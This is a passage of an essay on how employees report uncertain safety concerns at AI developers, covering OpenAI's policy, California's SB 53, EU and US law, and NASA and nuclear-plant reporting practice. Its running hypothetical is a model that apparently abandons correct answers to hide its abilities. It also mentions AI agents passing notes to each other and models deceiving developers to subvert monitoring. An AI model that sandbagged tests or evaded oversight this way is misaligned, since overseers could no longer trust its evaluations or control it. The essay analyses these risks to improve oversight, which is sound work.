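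The review's stated goal is to find out whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If the researcher's manager never mentioned the transcripts to the people who approve launches, a review should discover that and correct it. Something similar went wrong at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when the leaders responding to a security incident did not know what other staff had seen. But if the manager did mention the transcripts and everyone agreed they were noise, the right people would have decided with the available information. Compliance could then close the case without anyone rereading the transcripts, even if the decision was wrong.

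OpenAI says it handles safety concerns this way because evaluating them takes a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. Both reasons seem right. A compliance officer cannot tell whether a model's abandoned answer is suspicious, and another researcher rerunning the test would probably learn more than an investigator conducting interviews. Investigators also tend to look for somebody to blame, which could damage relations in a team where nobody has done anything wrong. But neither reason explains why there is no deadline. OpenAI could keep the review informal and still promise an answer within five days, or before the launch.

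The misconduct track covers some safety problems, because OpenAI lists intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. An employee who knows that a team deliberately skipped a required test should therefore get an acknowledgement, an investigator and an update. The researcher, whose concern is less certain but may be more serious, is promised none of these. The policy's warmest encouragement to unsure employees is also in the misconduct section, where OpenAI asks people to "tell us anyway" if they doubt that what they saw was serious enough.

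The nearest equivalent for safety concerns is much less encouraging. OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, sound reasoning and a meaningful debate. If so, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for a policy disagreement, but it could be bad advice for the researcher. Her manager means well and has a plausible argument, so she might conclude that she should drop her concern.

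### What California law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) fills some of these gaps for the gravest concerns. It applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and most of its duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds. Anthropic has published a framework for complying with the law, so it evidently expects to be covered too.

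Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* gives the text of the law, under which a large developer must offer an internal process for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken, and it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. If a safety report at OpenAI meets the law's threshold, these duties apply even though the company's own policy promises no monthly updates.

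That threshold is high. The researcher must believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

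Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is hiding abilities and, if it is, a 2% chance that those abilities would contribute to a disaster on this scale. Multiplying the two gives a 0.4% chance of 50 deaths, which is surely worth a few days of somebody's time. But the law sets no numerical threshold for "material", and she doesn't know which abilities the model is hiding, so she would struggle to call the danger specific. LawAI expects the difficulty of this calculation to discourage people from reporting.

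Another part of SB 53, closer to her case, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The researcher's test was designed to measure ability, so a model deliberately failing it might qualify. If the company agreed, it would have 15 days from discovering the incident to notify the state, by which time the model could have been on sale for almost a week. An employee can report the company for failing to notify the state, but only once the deadline has passed.

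The law also leaves a gap in protection for people who are unsure. An employee may use the anonymous internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger, but protection from retaliation requires the higher standard of "reasonable cause to believe" it. LawAI points out that somebody could use the process exactly as intended, have her name leak, lose her job and have no claim under this section.

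If she meets the standard, she would need to show in court only that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. State fines of up to $10,000 per violation are small for such firms, but she could also win damages.

The protection for warnings about catastrophic risk covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who reads transcripts of pre-launch tests probably qualifies. A contractor doing the same work probably doesn't, because legislators removed contractors from the bill, as a California State Assembly analysis records. OpenAI's policy covers its extended workforce, though.

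### What European law and the American bill would add

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive allows for more uncertainty. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. That information can include reasonable suspicions about breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. The preamble states that people who raise reasonable concerns deserve protection even without positive evidence, though unsubstantiated rumors do not qualify. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment.

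The directive does, however, require a report to concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas it covers. According to Longterm Wiki, these have included the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them properly and to assess and reduce serious risks. The researcher could plausibly argue that a test the model can deliberately fail does not meet that requirement, but is unlikely to think of this while looking at three transcripts.

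An employee's protections also depend on where she works. OpenAI's European terms, set out in an appendix, apply in member states where it has at least 50 employees. In them, OpenAI promises to protect good-faith reports of potential breaches even when it is unclear how the law applies, and not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorized staff without her consent unless the law requires it. OpenAI does not give a researcher in San Francisco either assurance in the same terms.

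American federal law has no equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version. The defense bill was not yet final in mid-November, when Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on weapons technology and Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). An employee deciding in early December 2026 whether to report could not count on these protections.

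Grassley's act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer this test to California's because courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. To show why it is needed, they imagine an OpenAI employee who saw the risk of the break-in at Hugging Face beforehand and believed it was a substantial and specific danger to the public.

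But the staff who saw agents passing notes in May probably believed nothing so definite. The example assumes an employee who is no longer unsure. When federal employees invoke the same test, courts consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be, and the researcher has no good answer to any of these. The act would be a real improvement for someone who already knows what the danger is.

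The table applies the wording of each rule to five concerns. The answers are interpretations, and courts could disagree with them. The last concern is a clear rule violation, included for comparison.

| Concern | Anthropic: formal report | OpenAI: safety track | SB 53: protection from retaliation | EU directive | US bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three transcripts suggest hidden ability | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Possibly | Doubtful |
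| Agents leave each other notes | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Possibly | Doubtful |
| A safety test looks too easy | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
| A launch feels rushed, but every check is done | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A team skipped a test the company had publicly promised | Yes | Yes, or misconduct | Yes | Probably | If the danger is specific |

OpenAI's safety track is the only one that accepts all five, but it has no deadline and no formal investigation. The other rules offer a firm commitment about what follows a report, but they require more of the reporter first.

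Even the firm commitments are too slow for her. If she reports nine days before launch, the EU's seven-day acknowledgement would arrive before the release, but feedback may come almost three months after it. California's first monthly update and OpenAI's 30-day update for misconduct would both arrive about three weeks after the release. These periods suit a fraud investigation, where investigators reconstruct past events, but a concern about a launch is much less useful once the launch has happened.

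### What other companies publish, and how outsiders rate the policies

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), though AIWI had earlier acknowledged that some companies publish fragments. In its survey response, collected in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google pointed to its public code of conduct and wrote that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Those internal policies are available to Google's researchers but not to people considering a job there.

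The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies out of 10 on a long list of criteria. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Google came first even though most of its rules are private, probably because the institute considered companies' survey answers. The scores date from November 2025 and are out of date, because Anthropic has since published its policy and OpenAI has revised its own.

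On the individual marks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all got full marks for protecting people who make honest mistakes. All eight companies got zero for acknowledging a report within seven days. Google got 2 for telling the reporter within three months what had happened, and everybody else got zero. So in late 2025, several companies told employees that they were allowed to be wrong, but hardly any would commit to answering them. In the model of the decision to report, protecting honest mistakes should reduce *f*, the penalty for a false alarm. A commitment to answer affects *h*, the chance that a true report leads to action, because an employee who hears nothing will assume that nobody is doing anything.

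The institute's newer index grades companies' safety practices as a whole. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Because the grades cover far more than reporting channels, they are a poor guide to whether a particular company would listen to the researcher.

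AIWI examined OpenAI's policy more closely. It found that the new version addressed, at least in part, eight of the 13 recommendations it had sent the company on the previous one, including three of the five it considered critical. It approved of the separate category for safety concerns and of the central role for Compliance, since the old policy had relied heavily on company lawyers. It also praised the two-day and 30-day timelines but did not mention that OpenAI sets them out only for misconduct, so the improvement for gray-area concerns is smaller than the assessment suggests.

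The lack of any appeal is the weakness AIWI found that matters most to the researcher. If Compliance decides the right people have already considered her transcripts, OpenAI describes no further step she could take inside the company, such as going directly to the board's safety committee. AIWI also found no sign that the company measures how well the system works or reports on its use.

It also doubts that employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court where no statute backs it. Most OpenAI staff work at will, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. An employee reading the policy may not realize that the company's promise and the law protect her to different degrees.

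AIWI therefore recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. In support, it claims that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US securities regulator involved people who had first reported internally. But most people start internally, including, by AIWI's own figure, 75% of those behind the regulator's successful cases. Most victims of retaliation would therefore have reported internally first even if doing so were no riskier than going outside. The gap between 75% and 95% may reflect some extra risk from reporting internally, although the two figures describe different groups and both come from finance.

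Legal advice makes sense for somebody about to accuse an executive, but finding a lawyer is a lot of work for a worry that is 80% likely to be nothing, and many people would drop the worry instead. AIWI's Third Opinion service suits uncertainty better. It lets insiders anonymously put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask whether models commonly abandon correct answers for worse ones and what else might explain it. The answers could raise or lower her 20% estimate considerably, provided she isn't afraid to talk to an outsider.

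### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). In a later letter, they warned that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

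An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust the work requires (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not say what information was involved.

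The researchers' accounts are more specific, and they differ. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

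Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of an IT error, and had reported this within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Koch founded AIWI and takes a side in this argument, but the details come from the researchers themselves.

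The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something that company procedures forbid. He can also break a minor rule that managers would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. Deciding between these possibilities would require knowing what the three shared and how OpenAI treats similar lapses by other staff, and neither is public.

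On either account, the written promises gave the researchers little to rely on. OpenAI protects reports to outside authorities, but it means government bodies, which METR is not. California's law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. OpenAI's policy lists mishandling restricted data and unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. In the notice that accompanies the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still prohibit. An employee whose job includes explaining safety problems to outside evaluators routinely comes close to revealing such secrets.

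For employees who stayed, the dismissals are evidence about how the company treats dissent. Suppose one of them previously thought there was a 20% chance that OpenAI punishes people for inconvenient safety work. Suppose also that a company that does this has a 50% chance of dismissing people like these three in a given year, and that a company that treats dissent fairly has a 10% chance of doing so for ordinary reasons. After the news, she should raise her estimate from 20% to 56%. The numbers are invented, but the written policy wouldn't affect the result whatever they were, because both kinds of company would publish one. The same is true of a statement that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety.

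The effect on reporting can be large. If the penalty for a false alarm is 100 at a company that punishes people and 5 at one that doesn't, her expected penalty rises from 24 to 58. With the other starting values unchanged, her reporting threshold rises from 39% to 58%. But if she thinks a fair company would have a 30% chance of dismissing someone for such a lapse, rather than 10%, her suspicion that the company punishes people rises only to 29% and her threshold to 46%. OpenAI could therefore repair some of the damage by making its explanation easier to believe, for example by showing the evidence to an outsider whom both the company and its staff trust. This would help much more than repeating the promise of no retaliation.

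The October dismissals followed a similar one in January, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said this was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining employees will take this as a warning. A company that had not retaliated would also have trouble proving it, for much the same reason.

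The effect on other employees is easy to overstate. Colleagues of the three may know facts that outsiders don't, and some may think the company was right. None of the accounts centers on an anonymous report to the Integrity Line, so an employee who would have used it in September has no direct evidence that it has become less safe. Employees who deal with evaluators and other companies now have the most reason to be careful. The researcher with the three transcripts might still write to Compliance, but she would probably hesitate to ask someone at METR whether they had seen anything similar.

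## The Columbia shuttle: engineers asked to prove the danger

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Nobody could see what damage it had done. Engineers at NASA and its contractors were worried but could not prove there was a danger, and they had about two weeks to settle the question before the shuttle returned. On February 1, as Columbia reentered the atmosphere, hot gas got into the wing through the damage and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

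Unlike most people in the research on employee silence, these engineers spoke up. They asked for photographs of the wing three times, by three routes, and got none. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the fullest account of how the requests failed and reproduces many of the emails and parts of the meetings.

### Three requests for a photograph

NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike the morning after launch. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and none of their cameras had a clear view of the impact. The US military had equipment that could photograph a shuttle in orbit. Bob Page, who chaired the analysts' group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to get such pictures. Hale agreed to look into it and phoned a military representative five days later.

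By then a Debris Assessment Team of NASA and contractor engineers was analyzing the strike, and its members wanted pictures too. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, passed on their concerns to Lambert Austin at NASA, who phoned a different military office and said he was only gathering information. The team also assigned its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to request pictures. On January 21 he emailed a manager in his own engineering department, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" No mission manager was directing the team, so its members used the chain of command they knew. The managers running the mission saw the request as an engineer's wish rather than an operational need.

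On the morning of January 22, Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the calls he and Hale had made. Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. All of them said no, and a NASA liaison officer cancelled the request to the military within 90 minutes. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team.

According to the board's reconstruction, Ham knew that somebody had asked for pictures and stopped the request, although she has said she did not know that the engineers analyzing the strike wanted them. Managers had spent the morning finding out who was asking for the pictures instead of why. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003), by contrast, described a breakdown that left Ham unaware of the three requests.

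The refusal was partly an answer to Hale's call, but the engineers took it as the final answer to their own request and began to wonder whether their analysis was worth continuing. A short written reply, with a reason and a name on it, would have shown them that nobody had yet considered their case.

### The email Rocha did not send

Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, had already emailed a manager on January 19 to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and had received no answer. After the refusal he wrote another email, calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and warning of "potentially grave hazards". He also cited the NASA safety posters that told staff, "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it.

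Rocha told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to try to get the pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data. Detert and Edmondson found a similar belief about solid data among corporate employees, but Rocha was probably right about his managers. Other members of the team said they had feared ridicule from peers and managers if they pressed the point.

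Conte raised the matter anyway with Leroy Cain, a flight director. Cain checked with a colleague and wrote that he considered it "a dead issue".

### Needing the picture to get the picture

A United Space Alliance manager had told Pam Madera, Rocha's co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". The team's members decided that their need was important but they could not call it mandatory. When investigators later asked them what "mandatory need" meant, most of them shrugged. To justify the pictures, they had to show that the wing was probably dangerously damaged, but they could not show that without the pictures.

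In the meantime they had a computer model called Crater, which estimates how deep a piece of debris will dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had tested it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was roughly 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. A similar model, tested with ice, suggested that debris striking the wing's front edge at more than 15 degrees would penetrate it. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit that edge at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that the foam would not get through because it is lighter than ice, but the foam had made the fatal hole in that edge.

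On January 24, the team reported that its analysis had not shown a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. Engineers filled the room and lined the hallway. An hour later, Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the mission, summarized the findings aloud for Ham's team. He mentioned the uncertainty, but Ham asked mainly whether the damage would be a "turnaround issue", meaning repair work before the next flight. McCormack agreed that it would. The official minutes left out the discussion.

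The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that program managers had required engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to show that it was safe. Missing information therefore counted in favor of continuing. The less the engineers could see of the wing, the weaker their case was, and a weak case was reported to Ham as "no safety-of-flight issue."

Requiring proof of safety instead of proof of danger would not have settled the matter, because nobody could have proved Columbia safe and it had to come down somehow. Such a requirement works best where stopping is possible and causes fairly little disruption, as with OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts. For Columbia, the useful rule would have covered only the next step, requiring anyone who wanted to refuse the pictures to explain why they weren't worth taking.

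The engineers were unsure. On January 26, after the last part of the analysis, Rocha himself wrote that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The next day an engineering manager asked him and several others whether they agreed with that conclusion. They all did, but they still wanted pictures. If the manager had asked what they most wanted to check, they would probably have mentioned the wing.

### How earlier strikes made this one look routine

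NASA's original design rules did not allow the fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. Columbia nevertheless needed more than 300 new tiles after its first flight in 1981, and debris damaged the shuttle on every flight after that. Engineers and managers came to treat foam shed by the tank as a maintenance problem.

The part of the tank that shed foam onto Columbia had also lost foam on at least six earlier flights. NASA noticed four of these losses at the time. It classed the first three as anomalies, which somebody had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. After the fourth, in October 2002, managers rejected a recommendation to class it as an anomaly too. They ordered a study instead, and its due date slipped until after Columbia's planned landing. At a review that month, the manager of the tank project argued that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight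 issue. Ham privately called this reasoning "lousy" in an email on January 21, while Columbia was in orbit. She seems to have worried mostly about the next launch, which NASA might have to postpone if the argument failed. NASA was trying to meet a fixed date in February 2004 for a space station component, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it.

The strongest warning came from the shuttle Atlantis in 1988, when debris left 707 marks on it and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under the missing tile, and the mission's commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, thought the heat might otherwise have burned through. NASA had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia flew without the arm in 2003, so its astronauts would have needed a spacewalk to see the front edge of the wing.

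Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, studied why organizations learn so little from events like this. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure, and they argue that people feel safer after one. In one experiment, they gave all participants the same failure data and gave one group an additional paragraph about near misses. They found that people often treated near misses as successes and went on to make riskier decisions. A lucky escape can lower the risk people feel without giving them much reason to lower the risk they would calculate.

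Four harmless foam losses are some evidence of safety, but very little. If each large piece of foam from that part of the tank had a one-in-four chance of destroying the shuttle, four in a row would still be harmless 32% of the time. Managers also knew that debris had never destroyed a shuttle in more than 100 flights. That was decent evidence about popcorn-sized pieces of foam, but weak evidence about a piece that a Boeing analyst compared to a large cooler.

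AI developers can make the same mistake with odd transcripts. If the last five were followed by releases with no visible harm, the sixth will look like noise, even if nobody investigated the first five.

### A cheap check and an expensive stop

Shuttle managers had a reasonable reply. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 marks on their tiles, and a program that treated each mark as an emergency would never fly. Ham worried that turning Columbia to face a camera would interrupt its experiments. She also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, or that anyone could do anything about what they showed.

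The last two objections were guesses. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do, and there is no evidence that anyone tried to find out. After the accident, the board asked NASA to study whether it could have saved the crew. NASA concluded that technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready to launch by February 10, five days before Columbia ran out of the canisters that cleaned its air. The rescue would have been challenging but feasible if managers had known of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, which was the day they called off the military. Page's request came early enough, but Rocha's was probably too late unless everybody moved very fast.

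The reply also treats looking at the wing and acting on the worry as one decision, although their downsides were very different in size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the downside of taking the pictures is 1 unit, that of a spacewalk to inspect the wing is 50, and that of a rescue flight is 2,000, including the danger to a second crew. The downside of losing Columbia and its crew is 10,000. A rescue works half the time. If there is serious damage, the pictures have a 50% chance of showing it and a spacewalk is certain to.

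| Action | Cost | How likely serious damage must be for the action to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Take pictures | 1 | 0.07% |
| Inspect the wing on a spacewalk | 50 | 1.7% |
| Launch a rescue without looking | 2,000 | 40% |

A 1% chance of serious damage easily justifies taking pictures but not a spacewalk. If the pictures suggest damage, that chance rises and the spacewalk becomes worthwhile. Ham's managers in effect demanded enough evidence to justify a spacewalk before they would approve the pictures.

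In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that tile failures would destroy a shuttle about once in 1,000 missions, and that debris accounted for about 40% of that risk. That puts the risk from debris at about 0.04%, just below the threshold for taking pictures, on an ordinary flight where no one has seen a large piece of foam hit the wing.

Small checks do add up. Somebody has to study the pictures, and unclear ones lead to requests for more. In its rescue study, NASA assumed that the pictures would be inconclusive and that only a spacewalk would settle the matter. An organization with many small worries also needs a way to sort them, and nuclear plants have developed this much further. But one set of pictures would have addressed many worries about the wing at once. The hypothetical researcher with three odd transcripts is in a similar position. She needs much less evidence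 to justify rerunning her test, which takes some computing time and a day or two of work, than to justify postponing the launch, which is far more expensive.

### What NASA changed

The board recommended requiring pictures of every shuttle in orbit and an early inspection of the heat protection on every mission. When flights resumed in 2005, crews examined the wings with sensors on a long boom. This was perhaps the best reform for worried engineers, because they no longer had to persuade anybody that an inspection was necessary.

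NASA also changed who could object. During Columbia's flight, its most senior safety official had deferred to the shuttle program when someone asked him about pictures. After the accident, NASA set up an independent technical authority, made up of senior engineers who control technical standards and exceptions to them. These engineers don't answer to the managers responsible for a program's budget and schedule. NASA also adopted a formal dissent procedure. Someone who thinks a disagreement is important enough can have it written down and taken to higher management, as far as the head of the agency if necessary. The procedure would have given Rocha an approved way to take his request above the people who refused it.

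The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, founded in 2003, can run its own tests and analyses of a program's problems. This helps an engineer who is asked to prove a danger more directly than a right to dissent, which lets her argue again but only with the same evidence. An AI developer could set up a similar small group, with its own computing budget and access to the models, and the researcher could give it her transcripts.

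The shuttle's later record can't show whether these reforms worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but at the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of such a run was already about two in three. There was also reason to doubt that reforms would last. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organization at NASA 17 years after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, but found one struggling to hold together.

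### Starliner, 2024

Boeing's Starliner capsule is a better test, because NASA staff disagreed about its safety while its crew was in orbit. It took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024 for a mission meant to last eight to 14 days. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. NASA ran tests on the ground, brought the capsule back empty in September, and flew the astronauts home the following March on a SpaceX craft.

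NASA chose the cautious option and brought the capsule back empty. The decision was justified, because another thruster failed during the descent and left only one backup. If that had failed too, a crew on board would have died. In early 2025, NASA's outside safety panel praised the agency for "demanding proof that the mission was safe" rather than leaving dissenters to prove it was unsafe, The Spokesman-Review reported.

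NASA's own investigators later based their organizational findings on 66 interviews with people ranging from line engineers to senior managers. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that some interviewees felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Interviewees described yelling in meetings, and one compared arguing the opposing position to "pushing a rock uphill". The investigators concluded that overly optimistic presentations by strong personalities at NASA and Boeing had discouraged dissent.

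Both accounts may be accurate. The panel judged the rule that senior leaders finally applied, while the interviewees remembered how it felt to argue for that rule all summer. If so, NASA's reforms may have improved the final decision more than they helped the people who had to speak up along the way. A formal dissent procedure still existed, but an engineer who has just been shouted at may not want to draw more attention by using it.

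The panel later found fault too. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, an account of one of its meetings, reports that former astronaut Charlie Precourt said nobody was sure for a long time who was responsible for the risk or the decision, and that he blamed this on the lack of a declared mishap. Declaring one would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. Similarly, in 2003 managers never gave the Debris Assessment Team the official status that would have put it under a program manager with set duties.

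NASA had also kept its old habit of tolerating near misses. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said that investigators of those flights had often stopped before finding the cause or accepted a problem as unexplained. The Space Review reported that NASA then accepted the risk of more thruster trouble on the flight with astronauts aboard, without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat.

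Starliner's crew also had an alternative that Columbia's lacked. They were docked at a space station, and another company's spacecraft was available to fetch them. NASA could therefore refuse to use a doubtful capsule without improvising a rescue, though the decision caused months of disruption and some embarrassment. NASA's managers may have listened better in 2024 than in 2003, or it may just have been much easier for them to agree with the people who were worried.

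## Nuclear plants: recording every problem and grading it afterwards

A worker at a US nuclear plant who sees something wrong doesn't have to show that it matters. She writes a short condition report about, for example, a dripping valve, a confusing instruction or a missing label, and other people decide how serious the problem is. Nuclear plants do this thousands of times a year. The engineers worried about the space shuttle Columbia, by contrast, had to show that their concern was important before anyone would look into it.

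The reports go into the plant's corrective action program, its system for finding problems, ranking them by safety significance and tracking them until they are fixed. Federal rules specify this program only in outline. Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the main rules for nuclear plants, requires operators to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures, defective equipment and departures from requirements. If a condition is significant, the operator must also find its cause and prevent it from happening again.

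Criterion XVI therefore contains two grades, but it doesn't specify who should assign them or give every worker the right to file a report. Those features come from industry practice and from pressure by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), inspectors check that staff enter problems "at a low threshold". They count a wrong grade for a significant condition as a failing. If a department finds few problems itself, they treat this as a possible sign that its threshold is too high.

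Plants have their own names for the grades, which usually amount to these:

| Grade | Invented example | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|
| Not adverse to quality | A broken light in an office corridor | Puts it on an ordinary maintenance list |
| Condition adverse to quality | A small leak from a safety pump | Fixes it, sometimes after a brief look at the apparent cause |
| Significant condition adverse to quality | Two safety pumps fail from the same fault | Finds the root cause, acts to prevent a repeat and checks later that the action worked |

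The grade also affects the deadline, which each plant sets for itself. In 2000, the Palo Verde plant in Arizona aimed to keep the average age of its evaluations at 28 days and to have fewer than 75 reports open longer than 180 days.

### A patch of oil at Millstone

That year, industry teams visited six plants with well-regarded programs. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Corrective Action Program Benchmarking Report* (2000) describes their findings. Its account of the Millstone plant in Connecticut is detailed enough to trace how a hypothetical report would move through the system.

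A mechanic walking past a cooling-water pump notices a saucer-sized patch of oil. She enters what she saw, and where, into a computer system that replaced paper forms a few months earlier. Within 24 hours, qualified screeners check whether the pump can still function, whether the plant has to notify the NRC, and whether anyone is in danger, and they see no urgent problem.

The report then goes to a review team from several departments, which meets every day to grade new reports and assign each to a department. Millstone got about 7,300 reports a year, so the report about the oil is one of roughly 20 that day. The same people attend regularly, so one of them may remember oil under another pump last month. The team gives the report a low grade and assigns it to maintenance, where somebody finds a worn seal and replaces it. Before the report is closed, someone tells the mechanic what the problem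 was, in person if possible.

She might even win the plant's "Good Catch of the Day" award. One of the six plants gave a five-pound can of tuna as a trophy, which staff apparently coveted.

If the team had given the oil problem the highest grade, a trained analyst would have written a root cause evaluation. A mentor would have had to score it at least 80% before it went to senior managers, who would also have reviewed about six months later whether the fix was working. The mechanic would not have had to do any of this work.

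### How separate grading lowers the threshold

In the model of the decision to report, a short form reduces *c*, the downside of any report, and a tolerant reception reduces *f*, the penalty for a false alarm. Separate grading also changes what the mechanic is claiming. "There is oil under the pump" is true whether or not the pump is about to fail, so she can be almost certain she is right even if she sees only a 5% chance of a serious fault. If reporting a harmless patch of oil doesn't hurt her reputation, *f* is zero. With *c* at 2 and the other starting values unchanged, her reporting threshold falls from 36% to 4%.

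Now suppose the form makes her choose between high, medium and low severity. Neither "high" nor "low" expresses "probably nothing, but I can't tell". If she picks "high", she will probably look like an alarmist. If she picks "low", the screeners may leave her report until last, and if the pump fails, she is the person who called it minor.

No study seems to compare the two kinds of form at nuclear plants. The nearest evidence is a decision at Palo Verde, where senior managers rejected a proposed fix to the reporting process because it would have made reports harder to enter. They suggested more training instead. The decision shows what experienced managers believed about barriers to reporting, but they did not test that belief.

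There is also a case for asking reporters how worried they are, and why. The mechanic has seen the pump, while the review team has only two lines of text, so her opinion may be the most useful thing she could add. An optional question would record her opinion without making her responsible for the grade. The hypothetical researcher with three odd transcripts could answer it easily.

Staff can still have reasons to keep quiet even when a problem is easy to enter. NRC inspectors ask whether a supervisor must approve an entry, and whether this affects what people report. They also look for staff who keep quiet because a report would add to an already heavy workload. The mechanic's own crew may have to replace the seal, so colleagues who would never punish her for reporting it might still be annoyed if she does so on a Friday afternoon.

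### Davis-Besse, 2002

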